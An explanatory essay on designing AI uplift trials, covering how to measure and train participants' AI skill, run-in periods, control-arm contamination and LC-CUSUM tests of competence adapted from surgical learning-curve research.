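Hours of use are less subjective, but people misremember them, and some use AI for hundreds of hours on easy requests. With participants' permission, a team can check their account logs, which show how recently they used AI, what kinds of work they used it for and whether they have used agents. This information is worth collecting before the trial, since METR learned of one developer's long experience only after publishing its first results. But the logs are a poor basis for scoring skill, because participants were doing different work.

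Written tests have the advantage that everyone answers the same questions. Many cover what AI is and how it behaves, which a person can know without being good at using it. Questions about realistic situations may measure that skill better. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test, used with US Navy and Marine Corps trainees, with questions about what had gone wrong with an AI system or how to fix it. Scores correlated well with performance in a practical competition. However, the test was originally one of the competition's tasks, so it may predict performance less well elsewhere.

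The most direct measure is to watch people use AI on harmless tasks and score the results. Few researchers have done so. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of them based on performance. It also faults existing tests of people working with AI for including many tasks the AI can do alone. If a model can solve eight of ten tasks from a pasted question, someone with no skill scores 80%, and only the other two tasks can distinguish between users.

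An uplift team should therefore try each task on the AI alone and drop those the AI solves. The team should also have a few people attempt the tasks without AI and drop any they find easy. The remaining tasks should require the skills the trial depends on, such as supplying missing context or noticing a wrong answer. Everyone should use the same version of the model, and the team should repeat these checks whenever it changes versions.

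The test also has to include enough tasks. With ten tasks and a pass mark of seven, someone who succeeds at 60% of such tasks in the long run would pass 38% of the time, and someone who succeeds at 80% would fail 12% of the time. With 30 tasks and a pass mark of 21, the weaker person would pass only about 18% of the time.

*Beyond AI Literacy* found no validated test for individuals that covers all the skills needed to work with agents, including deciding what an agent may do, recovering when it goes wrong and checking its work independently. A team would have to build its own test and check on a separate group that the scores predict how well people do on other tasks with AI.

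### Testing search skill as well

The entry test should include similar tasks that people do with search alone. Otherwise, a team might attribute uplift to AI skill when it comes from poor searching. Suppose practised AI users succeed at the main task 30% of the time with AI. If they are good at searching and succeed 10% of the time without AI, the uplift is 20 points. If they are out of practice at searching and succeed only 4% of the time without AI, the uplift is 26 points, even though they use AI no better.

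A team that wants to compare AI with search among people who are good at both should admit only those who score well on each. A team that wants to know what happens when ordinary people get access should admit people regardless of their scores and report the scores.

### Using the scores without selecting for subject knowledge

People who know a subject well may score higher on a test of AI skill that uses tasks from that subject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes CollabSkill, a test that observes workers using AI agents on tasks from their own occupations. That is a sensible way to measure how well people do their jobs with AI, but if a biology trial meant for novices used biology tasks to screen for AI skill, it would tend to admit people who already know some biology.

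The tasks should concern topics that nobody is likely to know, and a short briefing should supply the necessary facts. Participants might plan a timetable for an invented bus company or reconcile conflicting records from an imaginary library. A separate test, taken without AI, should measure subject knowledge. General ability will still affect all the scores, so even a well-designed AI test won't measure tool proficiency alone.

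Filtering on the scores is simple but requires testing many applicants. If 20% of applicants pass the AI test, a team needs to test 750 people to fill 150 places. If only half of those who pass the AI test also pass the search test, it needs to test 1,500. A trial of novices also needs an upper limit on subject knowledge, because good AI users may be better educated on average. As with experts-only surgical trials, the result would apply only to people like those admitted.

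Stratifying, which here means randomising within bands of scores, lets a team admit a wider range of people. But a team can't stratify on many measures at once. With 150 participants, three bands for AI skill and two for search skill make six groups of about 25. Adding three levels of subject knowledge makes 18 groups of about eight, some of which would be nearly empty. Conroy and colleagues cite guidance that more than two stratification factors are rarely necessary. In a novice trial, stratifying on subject knowledge as a third factor is less important because the entry criteria already limit it. Small trials can also use minimisation, in which a program assigns each new participant to whichever arm keeps the two arms most alike. With either method, the team should keep the exact scores for the analysis, since grouping scores into bands loses information.

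Even with balanced arms, a trial may not be able to separate the effects of AI skill and subject knowledge. Suppose that, of 100 participants, 40 are strong in both, 40 are weak in both, ten are strong only in AI use, and ten are strong only in the subject. Each arm would then have about five people from each of the last two groups, which is far too few to estimate their uplift. The team would need to specifically recruit more people from both groups.

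Finally, the team should tell applicants before the test that they may have to work without AI during the trial. If some applicants refuse to join on that condition, the team should still ask them to take the test. If they score much higher than the people who join, the trial has lost its most skilled users, and its estimate shouldn't be applied to such users.

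## Training participants before the trial starts

A team that can't recruit enough practised users can train participants during a run-in period before the measured part of the trial. Drug trials have long used run-ins. The *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence* lists several purposes for them, including selecting people who take their pills, checking that they tolerate the drug and familiarising them with the study's procedures.

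Before an uplift trial, the team might teach everyone the same skills, let people practise freely with the tool, or exclude those who do poorly or drop out. Free practice is closer to how an attacker would learn, but it leaves participants' skills more uneven, because some will spend hours on hard problems while others make only simple requests. Exclusion changes who is in the trial rather than what they can do, so it can raise the measured uplift even if nobody learns anything.

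### What drug trials show about exclusion

The case for excluding people who drop out during a run-in is that it preserves statistical power. In ASCEND, a drug trial run by post, more than 40% of the eligible people who began the run-in never reached randomisation, mostly because they didn't want to continue or didn't return questionnaires. According to *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*, randomising them immediately would have led to a "catastrophic loss of statistical power". If 40% of participants stop taking a drug straight away, the average effect of being assigned to it falls to 60% of its full size, and the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people to detect it.

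The usual objection to a run-in is that the result applies only to the kind of people who complete one. *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials*, by Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, examined trials that had excluded people for skipping pills, responding to a placebo, or not tolerating or responding to the drug. It concluded that a run-in can make a result more or less applicable, depending on which patients doctors apply it to.

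People who fail a run-in differ from those who pass. Rees, Mott and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized controlled trials*, studied a trial of calcium and vitamin D in which 12% of medically eligible people failed a three-month run-in, two-thirds of them because they took too few tablets. Among the men, 29% of those who hadn't finished high school failed, compared with 10% of those with some college education. The failure rate for men also ranged from 2% to 24% across study centres, so who passed may have depended partly on how local staff ran the trial.

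It is less clear that such exclusions change the measured effect of a drug. Murphy, O’Donnell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, compared trials of drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes. Their main analysis matched 32 trials that had a run-in with 76 that didn't. The drugs cut the risk by 17% in the run-in trials and 12% in the others. The ratio of the two risk ratios was 0.95 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.01), which is compatible with no difference, but also with a run-in turning a 12% reduction into one of about 21%. The run-ins also didn't clearly reduce the number of people lost during the trial, although that is one of the main reasons for having them.

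Exclusion could matter more in an uplift trial than in a drug trial. Drug trials mostly exclude people who don't take their pills, while a test of AI skill excludes people who lack a skill that may determine how much they gain. Suppose half of all volunteers would gain 20 percentage points from AI access and the other half would gain 8, for an average of 14. A test at the end of the run-in rejects a fifth of the people with large gains and four-fifths of those with small gains. The remaining people would gain 17.6 points on average, so exclusion alone raises the average gain by 3.6 points.

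Some of this selection is useful when the question is about determined attackers. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues describe a heart-rhythm trial whose run-in on the active drug made the result more applicable, because the people it selected closely resembled patients doctors were already treating. Someone intent on causing harm probably wouldn't give up after two dull training sessions, so excluding volunteers who do could make the sample more like the attackers the estimate should describe. Excluding people who attend every session but learn slowly is harder to justify, because a determined attacker may also learn slowly.

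The team should report how many people it excluded and why, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. The guidelines also call for analyses with and without the exclusions, but the team can't do both if people who fail the test never enter the trial. If the trial has enough places, the team could randomise those people too and report their results separately. In the example, it would find an uplift of 17.6 points among those who passed and 10.4 among those who failed.

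### How much a run-in changes the estimate

On the learning curve used so far, success with AI starts at 10% and rises towards 30% with a time constant of 20 hours, while success without AI stays at 10%. Suppose the trial lasts 40 hours and the team scores many small tasks spread evenly over that time. After a run-in of r hours, the average success rate with AI is

average = A − (A − S) × (τ/40) × e^(−r/τ) × (1 − e^(−40/τ))

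With no run-in, the average is 30 − 20 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.865, or 21.4%. A 20-hour run-in multiplies the subtracted term by 0.368, which raises the average to 26.8% and the uplift over the control arm from 11.4 to 16.8 percentage points.

| Hours of run-in | Average success with AI, τ = 20 hours | Average success with AI, τ = 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 26.8% | 12.5% |
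| 60 | 29.6% | 14.7% |

If people learn quickly, a 20-hour run-in reduces the number of participants needed from about 160 per arm to about 80, assuming these average rates, one score per person and an 80% chance of detecting the uplift. If they learn slowly, the same 20 hours add only 1.2 points, and the trial still provides very little evidence about practised users.

The benefit of a run-in also depends on when the team scores the tasks. A team that measured success only at the end of the 40 hours would find 27.3% without the run-in and 29.0% with it, because participants learn most of what they need during the trial. Run-ins are therefore most useful for short trials and for trials that score work from the first day.

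### Training before or after the random draw

If training comes before the random draw, nobody knows which arm they will join, so everyone has the same reason to take it seriously. People who drop out during training also can't unbalance the arms, because they leave before the draw. The trial then estimates the effect of AI access among people who complete the training. The drawback is that half of them learn to use a tool that the team then takes away.

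Training participants after randomisation avoids that, but it makes the training part of the treatment. The main analysis has to include people who quit during training, and it estimates the effect of being offered both the training and the AI. Excluding them would undo some of the benefit of randomisation, because people who quit one arm may differ from those who quit the other.

Hong and colleagues trained participants before randomizing them, but their results still depended on which participants were analyzed. Among everyone assigned to an arm, the uplift in cell culture was 13.6 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, it was 17.2 points, which was significant (P = 0.025). Each arm had 64 of these people, but the two groups may still have differed in other ways.

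### Training one arm or both

Suppose 20 hours of AI training raises success with AI from 10% to 22.6%, as on the curve. It also raises success without AI from 10% to 12%, because the course teaches people to plan their work and check their results. Twenty hours of search training would raise success without AI to 14%. The uplift immediately after training therefore depends on who received which course.

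| Training | Success with AI | Success without AI | Uplift in points | What the uplift measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10% | 0.0 | AI access for people as they arrive |
| AI training for the AI arm only | 22.6% | 10% | 12.6 | AI access and training together |
| AI training for both arms | 22.6% | 12% | 10.6 | AI access among people trained in AI |
| Each arm trains in its own tool | 22.6% | 14% | 8.6 | AI compared with search, after equal training |

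Training only the AI arm is a valid way to measure how much more a novice could do with a model and a course in using it than without either. It is a mistake only if the team reports the 12.6 points as the effect of the model alone. Hong and colleagues' trial and the Pakistani physicians' trial avoided that risk by training everyone.

For most threat-related questions, training each arm in its own tool seems the best comparison. An attacker without AI would also be working during the 20 hours that an attacker with AI spent learning to write prompts. Researchers must either train participants after randomly assigning them to arms or give everyone both courses beforehand, which doubles the training time.

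### A fixed number of hours or a fixed standard

If people learn at very different speeds, giving everyone a fixed number of training hours, such as 20, produces a group with very uneven skills. The estimate describes what people can do after 20 hours of training, whatever their skill level. Another team can easily repeat a fixed-hours design, and it suits a question about an attacker with limited time.

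Training participants to a fixed standard makes their skills more similar, but the slowest learners could need hundreds of hours to reach it. No trial can wait that long, so the team has to set a time limit. This excludes slow learners, so the estimate applies only to people who can reach the standard within the limit. The share who reach it is also a useful finding. If a third of novices get there in 40 hours, policymakers learn something about how many people could become practised users.

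### What to teach

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. They also interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Several stressed tool proficiency, as did the experts in Paskov and colleagues' study. Most thought participants should have AI training or already know the tools when a study aims to find the most a model could enable. These are impressions from a small field, and McCaslin and colleagues use words like "many" and "some" instead of counts.

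Many interviewees said that people in the AI arm often use AI less than researchers expect. For example, participants may not realise that they can upload a photograph of an experiment that has gone wrong. Other interviewees said that people rely too much on the AI and forget that they can also search the internet.

More training in prompting could reduce underuse but worsen overuse. A course should therefore also teach people when to give up on the chatbot, perhaps with exercises in which the AI confidently gives a wrong answer that a quick search would correct. Rewarding people for using the AI would push them towards overuse. In one example, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* counts participants as compliant if they use their assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. Using that threshold as a training target would have the same effect.

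Low use isn't always a mistake. Researchers may expect too much of a model, and participants who have seen it make errors may be right to consult it less. Before adding a skill to the course, the team should run a pilot to check that people who use the skill do better.

The course can teach general skills with the tool or skills close to the trial's task. If participants learn general skills on an unrelated problem, such as working out why a houseplant is dying, the trial's estimate applies to people who know the tool but have never used it for this kind of work. Practice on tasks similar to the trial's should raise success more, and the estimate then applies to people who have rehearsed, as a careful attacker might.

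Practicing on tasks similar to those in the trial also teaches participants the subject. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if only the AI arm receives training, it may "leak" chemical or biological knowledge to that arm and inflate the difference between the arms. They suggest that training both arms could avoid many such problems. But if the training teaches both arms enough biology to succeed on their own, the trial will understate how much AI helps people who know none.

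Trial designers can build some of what a course teaches into the software instead. McCaslin and colleagues mention interfaces that are easy and enjoyable to use, access to several models that can check each other's work, and a live video feed from the laboratory bench. These could help beginners who have had no practice, but the trial would then estimate the effect of the whole package, so its result wouldn't apply to people who have only an ordinary chatbot.

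### How training can distort the result

If the training tasks are too much like the trial's, people in the AI arm may succeed by repeating a routine, so the people who write the course shouldn't see the trial's tasks. The team can also check for this problem by giving trained people two harmless tasks that need the same skills, one in a familiar form and one in an unfamiliar form. If the tasks are equally hard for untrained people, a much higher score on the familiar one suggests that the trained people have learned a routine. A short subject quiz before and after the course would show whether it has also taught them biology.

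**Tired participants.** Fatigue can affect both arms equally and still shrink the uplift. If it cuts every success rate by a quarter, the 26.8% and 10% in the earlier example become 20.1% and 7.5%. The uplift falls from 16.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the risk ratio stays at about 2.7. Signs of fatigue include longer idle periods, fewer attempts and poorer attendance towards the end of the run-in. A few days' rest could help, but a long break would give people time to forget what they learned.

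Control participants who have just learned how useful a chatbot can be have more reason to use one secretly, and McCaslin and colleagues note that bonuses for success add to the temptation. If 10% of the control arm used AI throughout and did as well as the AI arm, control success would rise from 10% to 11.7% and the measured uplift would fall from 16.8 to 15.1 percentage points. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted using AI occasionally, and others may have used it without admitting it. Excluding those 4 didn't change the conclusions.

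Network logs can reveal AI use on the research team's devices but not on a participant's phone at home. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested locked-down laptops and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit without penalty that they broke the rules. Excluding these participants could unbalance the arms, so the main analysis should include them, and a secondary analysis can leave them out.

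If the AI arm has had 20 hours of coaching and the control arm none, people in the control arm may still be learning to search well when scoring begins. Their success rate would then rise faster than the AI arm's, and the measured uplift would shrink during the trial. Secret AI use in the control arm could produce the same pattern, but search histories should help tell the two apart. People who are learning to search will write more specific queries and find better sources. If participants begin to succeed with hardly any searches, AI use is a more likely explanation.

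If the model is updated after training, results should change suddenly across the AI arm on one date, whereas learning is gradual and depends on how long each person has practised. The two are easier to tell apart if participants start in different weeks. Updates can also make a model less helpful. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests. The team should ask the developer for a fixed version and run the same test prompts on it every week to check that it hasn't changed.

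Participants in a pre-release trial will probably have to train on an older model. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, according to lessons METR (2026) published from a researcher who helped run Hong and colleagues' trial. A team could keep a group of trained people ready, but they will have learned the old model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Someone who has learned never to trust the old model's DNA sequences may waste hours checking correct ones from the new model. A short session with the new model on unrelated tasks, before scoring begins, would give participants a chance to notice what has changed.

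## Testing whether a participant has practised enough

A team that trains participants to a fixed standard, rather than for a fixed number of hours, needs a rule to decide when each person has reached it. The rule has to work on successes and failures recorded one task at a time, from someone who is still improving. Medical educators often use a CUSUM (cumulative sum), a running score first used in factories.

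### From the factory to the operating room

The statistician E. S. Page described CUSUM in 1954 as a way to detect small, lasting changes in a process. Suppose a machine should put 500 millilitres into each bottle, give or take a few. If it starts to overfill by one millilitre, no single bottle will look wrong. But an inspector who adds up the differences from 500 will see the total rise by about 50 millilitres over the next 50 bottles, and can stop the machine when the total crosses a limit. According to *CUSUM*, an article that recommends the method to orthopaedic surgeons, researchers had applied it to laboratory tests and cough remedies by 1965.

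When surgeons use CUSUM to monitor operations, each failure raises the score and each success lowers it, but never below zero. Without that floor, a surgeon with a long run of good results could get much worse before the score reached the limit that triggers an alarm. A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to reveal a real decline, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation* explains.

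This works for practised surgeons because the test starts by assuming that performance is acceptable. A beginner's early failures would set off the alarm almost at once, and the lack of an alarm wouldn't show that a beginner was competent. Biau and Porcher (2010), in *A method for monitoring a process*, therefore reversed the null hypothesis, the assumption a test keeps until there is enough evidence against it. Their learning-curve CUSUM, or LC-CUSUM, assumes that performance is off target by at least a stated margin, and signals when the results show that it is within that margin. The general version checks for results that are too high as well as too low. Studies that count successes and failures use a single score, because a trainee's failure rate can't be too low.

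### The formula

After task t, the score is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + W)

where

W = ln[(1 − p0)/(1 − p0 − d)] for a success

W = ln[p0/(p0 + d)] for a failure

Here, p0 is the acceptable failure rate, and the formula compares it with a failure rate that is higher by a margin d. Everyone starts at zero, and a person qualifies when the score reaches the limit h. Anyone copying the formula from a published study should check it first. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* (Verhaeghe, El Hachem and colleagues, 2021), a study of doctors learning to collect eggs for fertility treatment, has "min" where the formula should have "max". With "min", the score could never rise above zero.

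Each W is the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the result from someone who fails at the rate p0 divided by its probability from someone who fails at the rate p0 + d. If the two rates are 20% and 40%, a success is 1.33 times as likely from the person with the lower failure rate (0.8 divided by 0.6), and a failure is half as likely. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so a score of 1.4 means that the results since the score was last at zero are about four times as likely from the person with the lower failure rate.

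### The hip-surgery simulator

*HipSim* (Rölfing, Jensen and Paltved, 2020) used LC-CUSUM with 32 first-year orthopaedic doctors in Denmark practising repairing broken hips on a virtual-reality simulator. With p0 at 10% and d at 5%, a success scored +0.057 and a failure −0.405. The limit was 0.74, so a trainee could qualify with 13 straight successes, and one failure cancelled about seven successes. To make the scoring easier to follow, the paper converted the scores to +1 and −7 and the limit to 13.

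According to Rölfing and colleagues, the test had a 91% chance of passing an adequate trainee over 50 procedures and a 12% chance of passing an inadequate one. The 12% figure fits a trainee who fails about 30% of the time. It is too low for one who fails 15% of the time (p0 + d). That trainee has a 12% chance of succeeding on all of the first 13 attempts, but about a 65% chance of at least one run of 13 successes in 50 attempts. These settings therefore screen out poor trainees but pass many who are slightly below standard. Reports of a false-pass rate should state which failure rate it refers to.

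The programme had three levels of difficulty, with up to 50 attempts at each, and 14 of the 32 doctors passed all three. Those who passed had spent about as much time on the simulator as those who failed, so requiring a fixed number of hours would not have separated the two groups. One doctor who ran out of attempts kept practising, reached the standard after 239 procedures and later got excellent ratings for real operations. A cap on attempts can exclude people who would reach the standard with more practice.

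After two years, 13 of the 14 doctors who passed were still in orthopaedics, compared with 9 of the 18 who failed. The difference may reflect determination more than skill, since some who left the specialty hadn't come back for the second day of training.

### An example with AI practice tasks

Suppose an uplift team gives participants a series of harmless tasks to do with an AI system, such as reconciling records from an imaginary library. The team considers a 20% failure rate acceptable and a 40% rate unacceptable, so p0 and d are both 20%. *Simulation‐Based Comparison of Standard Versus Rotational Laryngeal Mask Airway Insertion Techniques*, a trial with novice anaesthetists, used the same two rates. A success scores +0.288 and a failure −0.693. With h at 1.4, five straight successes are enough to qualify. One participant's record might look like this:

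| Task | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.288 |
| 2 | Success | 0.575 |
| 3 | Failure | 0 |
| 4 | Success | 0.288 |
| 5 | Success | 0.575 |
| 6 | Success | 0.863 |
| 7 | Success | 1.151 |
| 8 | Success | 1.438 (qualifies) |

The failure on task 3 would have taken the score to −0.118, but the floor keeps it at zero. Someone who failed the first 20 tasks would also be at zero and could still qualify on task 25. This is useful with learners, because their early failures are weak evidence of how good they are now.

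But the floor also gives weak participants repeated chances to qualify by luck. Someone who fails 40% of tasks has a 7.8% chance of succeeding on all of the first five, and the chance of qualifying grows with the number of tasks allowed.

| Tasks allowed | Chance of qualifying if the person fails 20% | Chance of qualifying if the person fails 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 67% | 24% |
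| 20 | 94% | 50% |

A limit of 1.4 is therefore too low for a 20-task run-in. If half of the trainees fail 20% of tasks and half fail 40%, about a third of those who qualify will be from the weaker half. Raising the limit, h, to 2.3, which takes eight straight successes, cuts a weaker trainee's chance of qualifying within 20 tasks from 50% to 13%. It also cuts a better trainee's chance from 94% to 68%.

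There is no simple formula for the right limit, so the team has to find it by simulation. The team simulates thousands of participants who fail 40% of tasks, applies the scoring rule up to the planned maximum number of tasks, and counts how many qualify. It then does the same for participants who fail 20%. The team can raise or lower the limit, h, until both error rates are tolerable, or allow more tasks if no limit is good enough. It should also simulate participants whose failure rate falls with practice, since it expects the real participants to improve.

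Waldstein, Bouché and colleagues set their limit this way in *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* (2021). Their trainees chose the size of an artificial hip socket from X-rays, a task closer to working with a chatbot than surgery is. In 10,000 simulated series of 120 attempts, a limit of 1.63 passed 94% of trainees who failed 15% of attempts and 10% of those who failed 30%. A medical student qualified after 94 real attempts and a more experienced doctor after 66.

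### The turning point that moves

Many surgical papers use a different kind of CUSUM, which has no fixed standard. Researchers subtract the average length of all the operations in the series from the length of each one and keep a running total of the differences. The total rises while operations take longer than average and falls when they are quicker. Researchers often interpret the peak as the point when the surgeon overcame the learning curve.

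Rakovich, Woodall and Steiner (2022), in *Comment on the CUSUM surgical learning curve analysis in Dimitrovska et al*, object that any decline in operating time produces such a hump, even a steady decline with no phases. Adding 30 minutes to every operation would leave the chart unchanged, so the chart can't show whether a surgeon is fast enough. In an earlier, longer critique, they found that two other common types of CUSUM are useful visual aids but easy to overinterpret, because they lack clear decision rules.

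In *Reply to Rakovich et al*, Dimitrovska, Chu and Li (2022) defended their division of a series of lung operations into three phases. They noted that the running total varied least in the middle phase, and that a curve fitted to it explained 89% of the variation, while a straight line fitted to the operating times explained only 42%. Neither point answers the objection. Any hump is flattest near its top, so the running total will vary least in a phase centred there. Adding up noisy numbers also smooths them, so a running total is easier to fit than the times themselves, whether or not the phases are real.

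Data from robotic surgery show how far the peak can move. In *CUSUM learning curves*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023) analysed three operations and divided the surgeons for each into four groups by how quickly they had done their first 20 cases. They plotted each group's average times over the first 50 cases and then over the first 100.

| Operation | Surgeons | Peak with 50 cases plotted | Peak with 100 cases plotted |
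|---|---|---|---|
| Groin hernia repair | 1,486 | Case 14 to 20 | Case 29 to 39 |
| Prostate removal | 1,094 | Case 17 to 24 | Case 35 to 49 |
| Womb removal for cancer | 737 | Case 19 to 29 | Case 39 to 47 |

The peak came later in all 12 groups when the chart covered 100 cases instead of 50, even though the surgeons and their first 50 operations were the same. Lin and colleagues work for Intuitive Surgical, which supplied the data from its robots, but the result follows from how the peak is calculated. The peak is where operating time crosses its average, and adding later, faster cases lowers that average, which moves the peak later. On an exponential learning curve with a time constant of 20 cases, the peak would be at about case 20 in a series of 50, case 32 in a series of 100 and case 46 in a series of 200. By those points, the surgeon would have made 63%, 80% and 90% of the eventual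 gain.

Researchers have long known that CUSUM is misused. *Quality control of surgical and interventional procedures* (Biau, Resche-Rigon and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 31 studies and found that the most common mistakes were mislabelling the chart or test and misusing the limits. The misuse continues. *Robotic‐assisted laparoscopic ureteral reimplantation using the LUAA technique* divides a CUSUM chart into learning, competency, proficiency and mastery phases. In *Starting up a cementless Oxford medial unicompartmental knee arthroplasty practice*, the "mastery" phase begins when operations start to take slightly longer. *An Umbrella Review of Systematic Reviews Evaluating Learning Curves for Surgical Procedures* (2026) found no standard way to measure or report surgical learning.

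An uplift team could easily make the same mistake by plotting how long participants take over their practice tasks. LC-CUSUM avoids this if the team sets the acceptable failure rate and the limit in advance. In *The Learning Curve in Robotic HPB Surgery*, Caringi, Delvecchio and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a descriptive peak from a standard chosen beforehand, and recommend checking the standard on outside data.

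### Moving averages, fixed tests and fitted curves

A moving average is easier to explain to participants. For example, the team looks at each person's last ten tasks and passes anyone who has failed no more than two. But someone who fails 40% of tasks has a 17% chance of passing on the first ten. Looking at the last 30 tasks and allowing six failures cuts that to 2%, but then nobody can qualify before task 30. Moulis, Duflos and Debourdeau compared the two methods by simulation in *Assessing two learning curve methods for detecting when a trainee becomes proficient* (2024). They found that a moving average needed a large block of tasks to perform as well as LC-CUSUM. They preferred LC-CUSUM but thought a moving average could be adequate in some settings.

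If people aren't improving, a fixed test is better than either. With 20 tasks and a pass mark of 15, someone who fails 20% of tasks has an 80% chance of passing, and someone who fails 40% has a 13% chance. LC-CUSUM with a limit of 2.3 passes the same share of the weaker people but only 68% of the better ones. It works better for people who are still learning. Someone who fails the first six tasks and succeeds on the next 14 would miss the fixed test's pass mark by one, but would qualify under LC-CUSUM at task 14.

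A team can combine the two by using LC-CUSUM to decide when someone should stop training and then giving a short test on new tasks. If the limit is 1.4, training is capped at 20 tasks and the final test requires seven successes out of ten, the chance of passing falls from 50% to 19% for the weaker person and from 94% to 82% for the better person.

Rakovich and colleagues recommend fitting a statistical model to the original measurements. A fitted curve can show whether someone is still improving or has levelled off below the standard, which an LC-CUSUM score of zero can't. But 20 pass-or-fail results give very little information about one person. Even if skill stayed constant, an observed success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Estimates of a starting level, a learning rate and a plateau from the same results would be even less precise. Fitted curves are therefore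 better for describing how a group learns, or for individuals if the team records something more informative than pass or fail, such as a score out of 100.

### Practice tasks of unequal difficulty

LC-CUSUM treats all tasks as equally hard unless the team adjusts the scores, but surgical cases are rarely equally hard. In Verhaeghe and colleagues' study, senior doctors chose straightforward patients for the trainees' first attempts. *Perioperative Outcomes and Learning Curve for Robotic Liver Resection* found that operating time rose by 26 minutes for each point on a difficulty scale but had no clear relationship with how many operations the surgeon had already done. The extremes of its CUSUM curves came from individual difficult cases, including one in which the surgeon also removed a kidney.

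Suppose a participant fails 20% of easy AI tasks and 60% of hard ones. If easy and hard tasks come up at random and equally often, the chance of succeeding on the first five is about 8%, but it rises to 33% if those five are all easy. An uplift team has more control than a hospital, so it can give each participant the tasks in a different random order.

The team can also calculate separate scores for each task. On a hard task that competent users fail half the time and weak users fail three-quarters of the time, a success would score +0.693 and a failure −0.405. A success therefore counts for more than it would on an ordinary task, and a failure counts for less. To estimate those failure rates, the team would have to test the task on a separate set of competent and weak users. Even with 50 people in each group, each rate would have a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points. Caringi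 and colleagues similarly warn that adjusted charts in surgery are only as good as the model that predicts each case's risk.

### Short series

Doctors who passed the hip-surgery programme and stayed in orthopaedics did an average of 89 simulated procedures in about three and a quarter hours, or just over two minutes each. If an AI task takes half an hour, 89 tasks would take more than 44 hours. The team also has to write many different tasks, because participants who repeated one would remember the answer.

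Researchers may be tempted to pass people on very few results. Giudice, Moro and colleagues (2026), in *Laparoscopic ultrasound eXAmination*, studied six surgeons learning to use an ultrasound probe during keyhole surgery. They considered a 10% failure rate acceptable and 30% unacceptable, set h at 1.6, and reported that all six became competent within two to five examinations. Under the formula above, each success would score +0.251, so nobody could qualify before the seventh examination, and one surgeon did only six. Either they scored the examinations differently or they declared the surgeons competent too early. *Determining the amount of training needed for competency of anesthesia trainees* used the same two failure rates and calculated that it would need at least 13 to 18 consecutive attempts.

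Shorter tasks would give an uplift team more results per hour, but they may not test whether someone can keep a long piece of work on track. The team could instead divide a long task into steps and score each one. An ordinary simulation would then give the wrong error rates, because one early misunderstanding can cause several failures in a row, and one good decision can lead to several successes. The team would need to simulate whole tasks, using pilot data on how often failures occur together.

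### Tools that change

If the AI system changes during training, a participant's score mixes results from two tools. Someone might reach the limit because the new model made the tasks easier. If the team can't keep the version fixed, it should recheck the difficulty of the tasks after the update and reset everyone's score to zero.

People who already know an older tool may also have habits to unlearn. The more experienced doctor in Waldstein and colleagues' study had planned about 200 hip replacements, but with a different technique from the benchmark. This doctor took 103 attempts to qualify when success meant matching the size the surgeon actually implanted, and Waldstein and colleagues think the need to relearn may be why. Feedback may be another reason, since the trainees saw the surgeon's plan after each attempt but not the implanted size, and the student never qualified by that measure.

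Once participants have qualified, the team can switch to an ordinary CUSUM to check that they keep up the standard. In the AI example, the scores change sign, so a failure adds 0.693 and a success subtracts 0.288, with the same floor at zero. If the limit is 2, three straight failures set off the alarm. Verhaeghe and colleagues monitored five senior doctors this way, and three crossed the limit at least once. The cause of an alarm might be fading skill, harder tasks or a worse version of the model. To help separate these explanations, the team could have a few people repeat earlier practice tasks with the new version before sending anyone back for more training.

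## Randomising people, tools and training

Making every surgeon competent at both operations in a trial comparing them takes time. Researchers can avoid some of this training and testing by letting each surgeon do the operation they already know and randomising patients between the two groups of surgeons. This is called expertise-based randomisation. Van der Linden suggested it in 1980, but few researchers took it up. Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues (2005), in *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials*, argued for using it much more widely.

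### Sending patients to surgeons who know the operation

In a conventional surgical trial, each surgeon does operation A on some patients and operation B on others, assigned at random. But most surgeons mainly use one method. In an example from Devereaux and colleagues, experts in A treat 70% of the patients in both arms and experts in B treat the other 30%. Suppose the operations are equally good, and every surgeon has complications in 10% of patients with their usual operation and 20% with the other. The complication rate is then 13% in arm A (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20) and 17% in arm B. A looks better only because its experts treat more of the patients, which is called differential expertise bias. If experts in A treat everyone in arm A and experts in B treat everyone in arm B, both rates are 10%.

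Devereaux and colleagues looked for the conditions that produce this bias in a trial of more than 1,000 patients with broken shinbones. The trial compared inserting a metal nail with and without first reaming (widening) the canal inside the bone. Of the trial's 139 surgeons, 74 answered a survey. In the year before joining, the typical surgeon had done 12 operations with reaming and two without. Before the trial, 87% had believed that reaming was better, and their views had barely changed after about 900 patients. Surgeons also departed from the random assignment more often in favour of reaming. They reamed in 40 of the 498 patients assigned to the operation without it, and left it out in five of the 510 assigned to have it.

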